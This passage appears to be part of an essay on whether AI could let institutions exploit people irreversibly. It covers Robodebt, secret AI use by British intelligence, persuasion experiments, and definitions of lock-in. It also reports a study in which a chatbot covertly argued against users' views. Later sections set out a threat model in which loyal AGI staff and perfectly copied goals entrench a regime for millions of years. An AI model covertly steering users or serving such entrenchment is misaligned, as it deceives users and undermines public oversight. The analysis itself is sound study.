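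A system of appeals can fail because of the volume of decisions, even when each decision is easy to understand. Suppose an agency's software makes a million decisions a year and gets 5 percent of them wrong, and one in fifty of the people wronged appeals. Even if a tribunal hears all 1,000 appeals and corrects every error, the other 49,000 wrong decisions stand. If different judges hear the cases, nobody may notice that the errors all have the same cause.

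A court can punish people only if they knew what was happening or should have known. When a ministry, a contractor and a model developer each control part of a system, each can blame the others. Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is becoming "a-legal", meaning that the law can't classify its actions as legal or illegal, because it is not a legal person and doesn't respond to penalties. This seems too strong for any system with an identifiable operator, because a court may be able to make the department that ran the software pay instead of punishing the software.

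Power that is used quickly is harder to stop in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail when information arrives late or action is badly timed. A court that takes two years to rule is a reasonable check on clerks working through a filing cabinet, but a poor one on software that can reach a whole population in a week. Stopping the software may also do harm. If an agency has dismissed the people who used to do the work, a judge who orders the system switched off may also be stopping people's pensions.

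### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually good test of oversight because the government later gave an inquiry more than 958,000 documents about it, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The scheme's automation was very simple. Its central calculation was a division, and it involved nothing that most people would now call AI.

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had earnings figures for longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services used what officials called income averaging, spreading those figures evenly across the fortnights and treating the results as people's actual earnings.

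Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (These rules are invented and simpler than the real ones.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

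| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,275 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the department would calculate a debt of A$5,525. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and people who need benefits for part of a year are among the least likely to do that.

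An average can be a useful hint that a claim needs checking. Officials had used it that way before, asking employers for records before deciding that somebody owed money. Whoever claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt the recipient had to do the checking. The department asked people to explain the difference between the two sets of figures, and if they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, it relied on the average and demanded the money. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so someone might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier.

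Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The department did not collect all of it, but The New Daily (2023) reported that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The public knew about Robodebt fairly early. By the end of 2016 it was drawing heavy criticism, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. The scheme lacked legal authority, and The New Daily describes evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was lawful.

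People who challenged their Robodebt debts could win without affecting anyone else's. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in many first-level cases. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and each settled only its own case, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep using the method on everyone else. Watchdogs also looked into the scheme without stopping it. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) points to the inquiry's damning comments on two of them, the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's office.

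In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful, and that November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The next year it reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government elected in 2022 had campaigned on a promise to hold this royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

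In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. A court approved the settlement in June 2026, by which time the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That September, parliament passed a law exempting the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits. The law affects about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

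It has been easier to get money back than to hold individuals responsible, and taxpayers paid the A$2.4 billion. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reported that the commission recommended civil and criminal action against several people in a sealed chapter. Sealing the chapter may have protected later trials, but it also kept the public from reading whom the commission accused.

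Elections did less than the courts to stop Robodebt. The government that ran the scheme won the 2019 election, more than two years after the criticism became widespread. The government's defeat in 2022 made the royal commission possible, but the scheme had already been over for more than two years.

Robodebt is evidence against irreversibility, because the government obeyed the court and returned the money. But oversight took more than four years to correct an error that was easy to understand, and an error inside a model that nobody can explain might last longer. The fault was in the rule, and a clerk applying it by hand would have produced the same false debts. Better software might have avoided them by checking actual fortnightly pay.

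### Exploitation or unlawful extraction

Robodebt has the three features of exploitation: the government gained money, the recipients were vulnerable because they relied on the department and often lacked old records, and the process was unfair. But Robodebt's victims never agreed to a bad bargain, as victims do in standard cases of exploitation such as the man in the pit. The government took money it had no right to, which looks more like robbery or an illegal tax. Benn and Lazar's definition also requires the exploiter to act intentionally, and some officials may have thought the debts were real, though each tribunal decision made that harder to believe.

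The two descriptions fit different parts of the scheme. Averaging produced a false claim that would have been just as false against a rich person, but a rich person would have sent it to an accountant and refused to pay. The scheme raised money partly because its targets couldn't easily do this, and making them disprove the debt took advantage of that weakness. Making them do so was exploitation in the sense of the first premise. Someone who thinks exploitation requires a bargain can call the whole scheme unlawful extraction instead, but an institution that could keep doing it after the public objected would be just as worrying.

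### British intelligence agencies

Robodebt's victims knew that the government was demanding money from them, but someone whose data a British intelligence agency analyses with AI will probably never find out. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, concludes that the agencies appear to use AI in many ways and almost entirely in secret. The software can probably map people's relationships, judge the mood of what they write, predict their movements and identify intelligence targets.

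Most of the account in Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* is inference because, as the group explains, nobody can use freedom-of-information law to get records from the agencies. The group relied instead on directors' speeches, procurement requests and leaks, and on what police forces and foreign agencies are doing. Its account could therefore overstate or understate the agencies' activities.

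The evidence about the law is firmer, because statutes are public. The full report, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, finds that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It also finds serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs their surveillance. One difficulty is that AI systems can retain what they have learned. For example, an agency might delete records on time but keep a model trained on them.

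According to Spyscape's *Spy AI*, the agencies need a warrant from a government minister and the approval of a judicial commissioner to use a bulk personal dataset, a large file mostly about people they have no interest in. The public first learned of these datasets in March 2015. Privacy International then obtained confidential files about them through a court case, and The Intercept (2016) described the files as a rare insight into the legal rules behind mass surveillance. By 2023 the agencies were proposing to replace some of the judicial approval with a quicker process in which they would authorise themselves.

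There is a good argument for some of the secrecy. Terrorists who knew which patterns the software looks for could avoid them, and publishing its error rates would show foreign spies where it is likely to miss them. Ministers, judges and inspectors with security clearance can also examine secret work on the public's behalf. New Zealand's intelligence watchdog, IGIS, included the agencies' use of AI in its plans for 2023/24. Britain's communications interception agency, GCHQ, commissioned Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva to study AI in national security, and they consulted civil society groups and lawyers as well as officials.

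This argument justifies hiding targets and methods, but not which kinds of automated decision the law forbids or how often inspectors find a breach. It also requires trust in officials' claims about what would harm security, and courts sometimes reject those claims.

On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, ordered the government to acknowledge whether it had given Apple secret notices, at least one of which reportedly demanded access to encrypted cloud storage. Newspapers had revealed the matter in February 2025, and the government had admitted it to reporters and to the United States, but it still refused to confirm it in court. Privacy International's *Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order to Apple* says that the government gave no detailed evidence that an admission would damage national security, though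 the group is a party to the case and so not a neutral source. The case is about encryption, not AI, but it shows that a court can overrule official secrecy. Even with a leak and a very rich company involved, that took 21 months.

Nothing here shows that British agencies exploit anyone, and the courts stopped Robodebt, so neither case satisfies both the exploitation premise and the oversight premise. But outsiders can hardly examine the British agencies, so the lack of known exploitation is only modestly reassuring.

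### Whether AI could change voters' minds

Elections check power only if voters can judge how people use it. If the owner of a popular chatbot could change voters' minds at will, elections could continue without restraining anyone. The two best experiments on this seem to contradict each other, mainly because they measured different things.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did hours of paid research. The table compares each group with people who chatted about something non-political.

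| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached using the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

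The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It replied almost at once with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

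Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not help much if the conversation took place the week before an election.

But everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that argued covertly during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the test began. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

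Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a specific basic income proposal by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single open conversation. The true effect of the covert argument could easily be zero, although a more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a small effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Forty percent of the group never saw the subject. A passing remark was also much less persuasive than a full discussion. People with the covert chatbot were somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect a company doing this by sending its chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the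 answers.

A determined company might have a larger effect, because it could train its model to be more persuasive, whereas the researchers only gave the chatbot instructions. But they chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects. The experiment also tested only arguments, not omissions. If someone asked about a Robodebt letter and the chatbot didn't mention the tribunal's decisions, it would be harder for her to judge the government, even if nothing the chatbot said was meant to change her opinion.

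Together, the experiments suggest that it is hard to secretly steer a whole electorate but easy to persuade people who are willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could favour rich campaigns, or the companies that supply the AI and can decide which positions it argues for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals.

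### AI as an aid to citizens

The economist Lionel Page expects AI to help voters as well. In *AI and democracy* (2026), he suggests that people could use AI agents to check what politicians say against the evidence and their past statements. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which using AI to investigate political questions made people more accurate and better at telling true information from false. The gains were about the same as from ordinary internet searches, but AI may save enough effort that more people bother to check.

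AI could also help monitor how politicians spend public money. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Rosie, software that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Rosie works because the public can access the claims. No similar tool could check how GCHQ uses AI, because there are no public records for it to search.

In Robodebt, a chatbot could have explained the averaging error to someone affected within a minute and written their appeal. If half of the 50,000 people in the earlier example appealed, instead of one in fifty, the tribunal would get 25,000 cases and would almost certainly notice the pattern. But it might not be able to hear them all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that agencies flooded with AI-written submissions may respond by adding fees or complicated forms, which would hurt poor people most.

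Page is optimistic only if people's AI agents serve them and the companies behind the agents have little central influence over what the agents say. Competition and outside audits make these conditions more likely, but someone whose only source of advice is a government chatbot would have to trust the institution she is trying to check.

### When voters approve of exploitation

Sometimes most voters know that an institution exploits a minority and support it anyway. Tough treatment of people on benefits can be popular, and the Australian government could have asked parliament to legalise income averaging. If parliament had agreed, the Federal Court might have had no grounds to stop the scheme, even though the debts would have been just as false.

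The oversight premise would then be false of the department, because the public could have stopped the exploitation and chose not to. Democratic oversight lets the public control an institution, but doesn't ensure that the public does so fairly. This is one reason to give courts the power to protect rights that a majority would rather ignore.

Approval counts as oversight only if voters know what they are approving. An Australian who thought the letters went to people who had cheated was not endorsing a scheme that invented debts. The public must also be able to change its mind. If the majority votes to take away the minority's right to vote, speak or go to court, it silences the people most likely to show that the decision was a mistake. It also gives the government powers it could later use against the majority.

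Some of the people an institution exploits may never have had a vote. Kenyan data labellers can write to an American president, but they can't help remove him, and American voters who get better AI products from the labellers' work have little reason to remove him on their behalf. American institutions could therefore meet all five conditions at home while companies kept exploiting workers abroad.

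## What "irreversible" and "locked in" mean

Australia could still undo most of Robodebt. The irreversibility premise is about exploitation with no such way back. People use "irreversible" loosely, for anything from a government that has filled the courts with its friends to the extinction of a species. The argument needs separate names for four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
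| Entrenchment | A holder of power has become harder to remove than before, but not impossible to remove | A president appoints loyal judges for twelve-year terms |
| Path dependence | An early event shapes later outcomes because each step makes reversing it more costly | Towns buy the software that neighbouring towns already use |
| Practical irreversibility | Nobody has an affordable way back to the earlier range of choices | A ministry has dismissed its clerks and would need ten years and most of its budget to replace them |
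| Strict irreversibility | No way back exists at any price | A thief publishes someone's medical records |

Practical irreversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. The trees may grow back and look much the same, but the ecology will be different. The chapter adds that scientists may one day recreate extinct species, so people can be wrong about what is strictly irreversible.

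Whether a change can practically be reversed also depends on who has to reverse it. A rich government could retrain thousands of clerks more easily than a poor one. People living under a dictator may be imprisoned or killed for resisting, and a reversal that takes eighty years would come too late for almost anyone who is already an adult.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

Path dependence can lock in an outcome even if nobody wants lasting power. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, the other becomes dangerous, and soon everyone drives on the same side. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one. By then, paying a few drivers to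 switch would achieve nothing.

Arthur modeled this process with two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Suppose towns choose one at a time, in random order, between two AI systems for running public services, A and B. Inspectors can audit A but not B. Half the towns value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each town that buys a system adds 0.1 to that system's value for later buyers, because towns can share records and trained staff.

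While sales are roughly level, every town buys its favourite. But if B gets more than 20 buyers ahead, it becomes the better choice even for towns that prefer A. From then on every town buys B, and its lead keeps growing. Persuading a town that prefers A to buy A would take a subsidy of just over 1 when B leads by 30, and more than 48 when B leads by 500.

The numbers are invented, but Arthur's general result is that small subsidies can't rescue a technology once the market has excluded it, while large ones may drive out the winner. His model leaves out strategy, such as a supplier that understands increasing returns selling B below cost until B is far enough ahead. The model also assumes that each new buyer keeps adding value. If that benefit levels off, both systems may survive.

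Path dependence can be very strong without being irreversible. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967. No driver could sensibly have switched alone, but the government could move everyone together. A government that depended on system B might find it harder to organise a similar switch.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Economists use "lock-in" for the point at which one technology has captured a market, but researchers who study the long-run future use it for something much larger. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The long run can mean millions of years.

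Suppose ten forms of world government each have a 10 percent chance of prevailing in the distant future, and then the result of a war raises one form's chance to 95 percent. Lock-in has occurred, even if the likely winner won't take control for another century. Human extinction would also count as lock-in. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. If they were people's actual estimates, a better forecast could count as lock-in even though nothing else in the world had changed.

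The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* rejects this definition because it requires deciding whose abilities count. If machines run a society and their designers gave them a strong dislike of change, it is unclear whether those machines "can" change it. A definition based on probability avoids this problem but doesn't distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's opinions forever from the settled views of a society that has thought about its values for centuries and would still listen to a good objection.

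Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, calls this the best definition available but prefers to drop the term, because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases MacAskill cares about most, the people in power could change their minds and reform society but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that lasts doesn't work well either, because a society might be stuck in a cycle of booms and crashes and never stay the same for long. Or one country might come to dominate the world and then change its system of government many times, while its early victory still affected everything that followed.

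MacAskill also points out that no sharp line separates "notable" uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty. He therefore asks whether an event could easily have gone differently, whether its effects will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and whether they predictably make that future better or worse. He guesses that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century.

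The ruler who could change course but won't is also a problem for the irreversibility premise. If he could resign tomorrow, it is literally false that *nobody* has a realistic way back. But he still dominates people who have to wait for him to resign, however easy resigning would be for him. The premise should therefore be that nobody other than the holder of power has a realistic way back. It should also cover a much shorter period than MacAskill's, since a regime that exploited people for two hundred years and then collapsed would barely count in a history of millions of years.

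Ordinary entrenchment might still grow into lock-in. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to keep power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling in each decade has about a 35 percent chance of lasting a century (0.9¹⁰). If it instead faces a 10 percent risk in each stage, and the stages start at 10 years and double in length, it has the same chance of lasting ten stages, or 10,230 years.

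The arithmetic doesn't show that any ruler could do this. Many have tried to make their power last, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years.

### Long-lived regimes

The Soviet Union lasted from 1922 to 1991. Soviet rule was irreversible in practice for a prisoner in a labour camp in 1950, since resistance could mean death and no foreign government was willing to fight a nuclear power to free him. Its collapse four decades later showed that it was not strictly irreversible. Such a regime can end for reasons that neither its rulers nor its victims control. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier.

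In Hungary, Viktor Orbán entrenched himself enough to become much harder to remove, but an election was still enough to remove him. He took power in 2010, rewrote the constitution, built a large propaganda system, and won three more elections. In April 2026 he lost to Péter Magyar, whose party took 71 percent of the seats in parliament.

Undoing Orbán's system has been harder than voting him out. Szelényi (2026), in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*, reported in June that many loyalists still held office, including the president, Tamás Sulyok, and that the European Union was withholding €16 billion over breaches of the rule of law. Magyar can amend the constitution only because his party has more than two-thirds of the seats. With 60 percent, he would still have replaced Orbán but would have needed other parties' votes to amend it.

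Magyar has used his majority quickly. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which in practice stops Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. In July Magyar moved against Sulyok and Péter Polt, another officeholder from the Orbán years. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) considers their dismissal necessary but perilous. Magyar's majority can rewrite the rules to remove Orbán's allies, and it could use the same power to protect its own.

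Many countries have recovered from a slide into autocracy. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, found that democracy broke down and later recovered in 46 percent of the slides that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. But recoveries often don't last. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) cites research finding that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture in the last thirty years suffered another autocratic episode within five years.

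Most recoveries also came quickly, usually within five years of the start of the slide, according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*. This doesn't prove that a country has only a few years to act before an autocrat becomes secure, because the weakest autocrats fall first. Those still in power after five years would be harder to remove on average even if none had gained strength. The definition of a recovery may also explain some of the speed, since *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a turnaround only if the return to democracy closely follows the slide. Orbán's defeat after 16 years shows that a late recovery is possible.

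North Korea's regime has lasted much longer. Three generations of the Kim family have ruled since the state's founding in 1948, and there was no known public resistance when power passed from father to son in 1994 and 2011. South Korea's spy agency now thinks Kim Jong Un's daughter, reportedly about 13, will succeed him, according to ABC News' *‘Like gods reigning over humans’* (2026). North Koreans have no say in the succession, and the state harshly punishes people who try to leave, so for them the regime is irreversible in practice.

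The North Korean regime's age is weak evidence of how much longer it will last. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year would have about a 46 percent chance of lasting 78 years (0.99⁷⁸), and would then have an even chance of falling within the next 69. North Korea is also famous because it lasted when so many similar regimes didn't. And the Kims still need soldiers and officials who could turn against them.

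### Removing the institution and repairing the harm

An institution may be easy to remove even when nobody can repair the harm it did. If a company leaks its customers' records, a court can fine it or a regulator can close it, but neither can get the copies back. Customers can change their passwords, but not their fingerprints or medical histories. The law can still limit some of the consequences, for example by forbidding insurers to use the records.

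Slavery was far harder to end. It was legal in much of the world for thousands of years, and the people who profited from it had laws, money and armies to protect it. The United States abolished it in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Abolition shows that people can end even a very old and profitable form of domination, though hardly anyone would consider that many deaths acceptable.

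Some of the harm done by slavery was strictly irreversible, and much of the rest lasted because those with the power to repair it did not want to. Nobody could free the people who had already died in slavery. Governments could have paid the survivors for their work, but mostly chose not to. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it set aside £20 million for the owners and nothing for the people they had owned.

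Permanent harm is therefore poor evidence that the institution that caused it is permanent. Compensation is equally poor evidence that people could remove the institution, since a secure autocrat might pay his victims generously to keep them quiet. But irreparable harm is still a reason to prevent abuse, even when voters could easily remove the institution responsible.

### The value of being able to change course

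When people don't know whether a new system will be good or bad, being able to reverse the decision to adopt it is valuable. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for environmental decisions, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A government that builds on a wilderness can't get it back, but if it waits a year, it can still build then, when it may know more about what the land is worth. Economists call the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more information arrives "quasi-option value", or option value for short.

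Apart from any losses from the delay, extra information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can miss the value of this information by replacing uncertain outcomes with their average. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that he had made this mistake.

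Suppose a government is considering an AI system that analyses everyone's tax and travel records. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the system is benign, which would be worth 100, and a 30 percent chance that somebody abuses it, which would be worth −150. The government could adopt the system irreversibly now. It could wait a year to find out whether the system is benign, losing 10 in benefits if it is. Or it could adopt the system now with a right to cancel, losing 20 if somebody abuses it.

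| Decision | If benign (70%) | If abused (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 100 | −150 | 25 |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if benign | 90 | 0 | 63 |
| Adopt with a right to cancel | 100 | −20 | 64 |

Irreversible adoption is worth 25, so it looks worthwhile by itself, but waiting is worth 38 more. That difference is the option value. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance of abuse is above about 6 percent.

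Adopting the system with a right to cancel is worth slightly more than waiting because the benefits begin at once. Laws that expire unless legislators renew them follow the same reasoning. However, the official who would have to cancel an abused system may be the one abusing it. If there were even a 3 percent chance that he could block the cancellation and cause the full loss of 150, waiting would be the better choice. Path dependence can also make the right less valuable. If the agency dismissed its old staff and the cost of cancelling rose from 20 to 100, adoption with a right to cancel would be worth only 40.

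Fisher explains that waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. If the government learned nothing during the year and adopted the system anyway, waiting would be worth 18, less than adopting at once. The government might also learn very little from a year of good behaviour, because officials who intend to abuse a system have good reason to wait until it is permanent.

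The argument for keeping options open can fail when only an irreversible commitment would produce the information needed to decide. Charlier shows this in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Similarly, a government may not discover how its police would use a surveillance system until they have it. A trial in one city could provide some of that information at less risk, but it wouldn't show what a national government would do with data on everyone.

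Option value can also be too small to matter much. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified preserving more forest, but estimating the forest's ordinary benefits correctly mattered much more. The most important number in the example may likewise be the 30 percent chance of abuse, which is a guess.

### When waiting is irreversible too

Delay can also close off options, as the OECD points out about climate change. A government that postpones action avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming, and some of the damage may be permanent. A sensible decision has to count both the unrecoverable spending and the permanent damage. With AI, patients could die while a hospital waited to adopt a system that would have saved them.

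People who oppose delay often mention rivals. Suppose that waiting a year creates a 20 percent chance of a hostile state gaining a permanent lead, which would mean a further loss of 200. The expected value of waiting then falls from 63 to 23, slightly below that of irreversible adoption. This danger may be real even though an official who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to exaggerate it.

The objection is much weaker against the right to cancel, since a government can adopt a system immediately and still keep a way out. To keep that way out, the government might have to pay for staff it rarely needs, maintain a second system, or accept slower decisions. In the example, it could lose up to 39 in these ways and still do as well as it would by adopting the system irreversibly.

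### Signs that reversibility is shrinking

Nobody can be sure that a decision is reversible without trying to reverse it, but some warning signs appear earlier. One is an increase in the time an agency would need before it could operate without its AI system. An auditor could ask for an estimate every year and occasionally test it by switching the system off for a day. If the estimate rose from a week to two years, the public would be losing its ability to reverse the decision to use the system, even if the agency had done nothing wrong.

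Another sign is that fewer people could stop the institution by refusing to cooperate. Automating a government's riot police would therefore be more worrying than automating its tax advice line, even if the advice line employs more people.

Laws and appointments can also show signs of lock-in. A government may lengthen judges' terms, or it may raise the majority needed to change a rule when it expects to lose an upcoming election. If a leader renews emergency powers for six months, then two years, then ten, this starts to resemble MacAskill's escape velocity. These signs can have innocent explanations. A two-thirds requirement can protect a minority's rights as well as a ruler's friends, so it matters who benefits from the change and whether the opposition agreed to it.

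Actual reversals are better evidence that a decision can be reversed than a formal right to reverse it. If courts still sometimes order the government to stop using a system, and the government obeys, the right to stop it clearly works. A right that nobody has used for twenty years may have stopped working without anyone noticing.

Another possible measure of lock-in, based on its definition, is how much informed people disagree about who will hold power in thirty years. If their forecasts converge on one ruler or party, the range of likely futures may be narrowing. But forecasters can agree and be wrong, as in 1980, when very few expected the Soviet Union to be gone by 1992.

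## Whether AI could make an exploitative regime permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest argument that AI could make a regime permanent. It assumes AGI that can do physical work through robots as well as office work, and it has three premises:

1. An institution could store detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, it could build AI staff that pursue those goals competently and faithfully until something outside stops them.
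3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set the institution up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

The institution's goals could be almost anything, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, honouring one religion or doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The argument doesn't assume that the institution exploits anybody.

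Millions of years is also much longer than the four-premise argument needs. A regime has about even odds of lasting 200 years if its chance of falling is 0.35 percent a year. For even odds of lasting a million years, that chance would have to be about one in 1.4 million a year. An objection that defeats the million-year claim may therefore not rule out two centuries of exploitation.

### Why regimes have fallen

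*AGI and Lock-in* names four things that have brought down governments or changed them, and considers whether AGI could remove each.

The first is foreign intervention. The Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government then rearmed. A world government would not face foreign intervention, but AGI would not create one automatically, because someone would still have to conquer the other countries or persuade them to join.

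Ageing and death also limit a ruler's hold on power. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. North Korea's leaders have differed in personality, health and competence despite efforts to keep the regime the same, according to Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in. Some rulers have tried to extend their lives. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in public money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

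AI systems don't age, and an assassin would have to destroy every copy of one. But longer life alone might not help a human ruler much. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power in some other way first.

New technology can change what people value and whom they obey. Farming brought larger groups together and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes decide who rules mainly when competing groups are fairly evenly matched. A regime with an overwhelming lead could survive inventions that would have toppled a weaker one, or stop people from inventing things.

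The last source of instability is rebellion. Sometimes a government's own soldiers launch a coup or stand aside while others do. Loyal AI forces would prevent this. At other times, rebels win even though the government's supporters fight for it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such a rebel victory would become implausible if the regime were powerful enough compared with its population.

### Keeping a perfect copy

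Earlier rulers could leave only written instructions, which never cover everything. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AI system could study the wishes of a regime's founders, discuss thousands of difficult cases with them, and answer questions long after they had died. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

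Storing such a system means storing a very long list of numbers, some of which a faulty disk might change. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each of three copies independently has a 0.01 chance of becoming corrupted between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupted, and the probability of that is:

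3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

More copies reduce the risk very quickly. The table assumes one check a year.

| Copies | Chance that a majority is corrupted between checks | Chance of losing the record within 1,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Almost certain |
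| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.03% | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 0.001% | 1.2% |

Engineers also have more efficient methods, known as error-correcting codes, which protect data without storing so many full copies.

All these figures assume that errors are independent. If there were also a one in 10,000 chance each year of an event that ruined every copy at once, the regime would have about a 10 percent chance of losing its record within 1,000 years, however many copies it kept. Worldwide natural disasters are rare, and *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid impact. Storing copies on different continents protects them from fires and earthquakes, but not from an engineer who sends the same faulty update to all of them or a ruler who orders their deletion.

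### From a stored goal to a working regime

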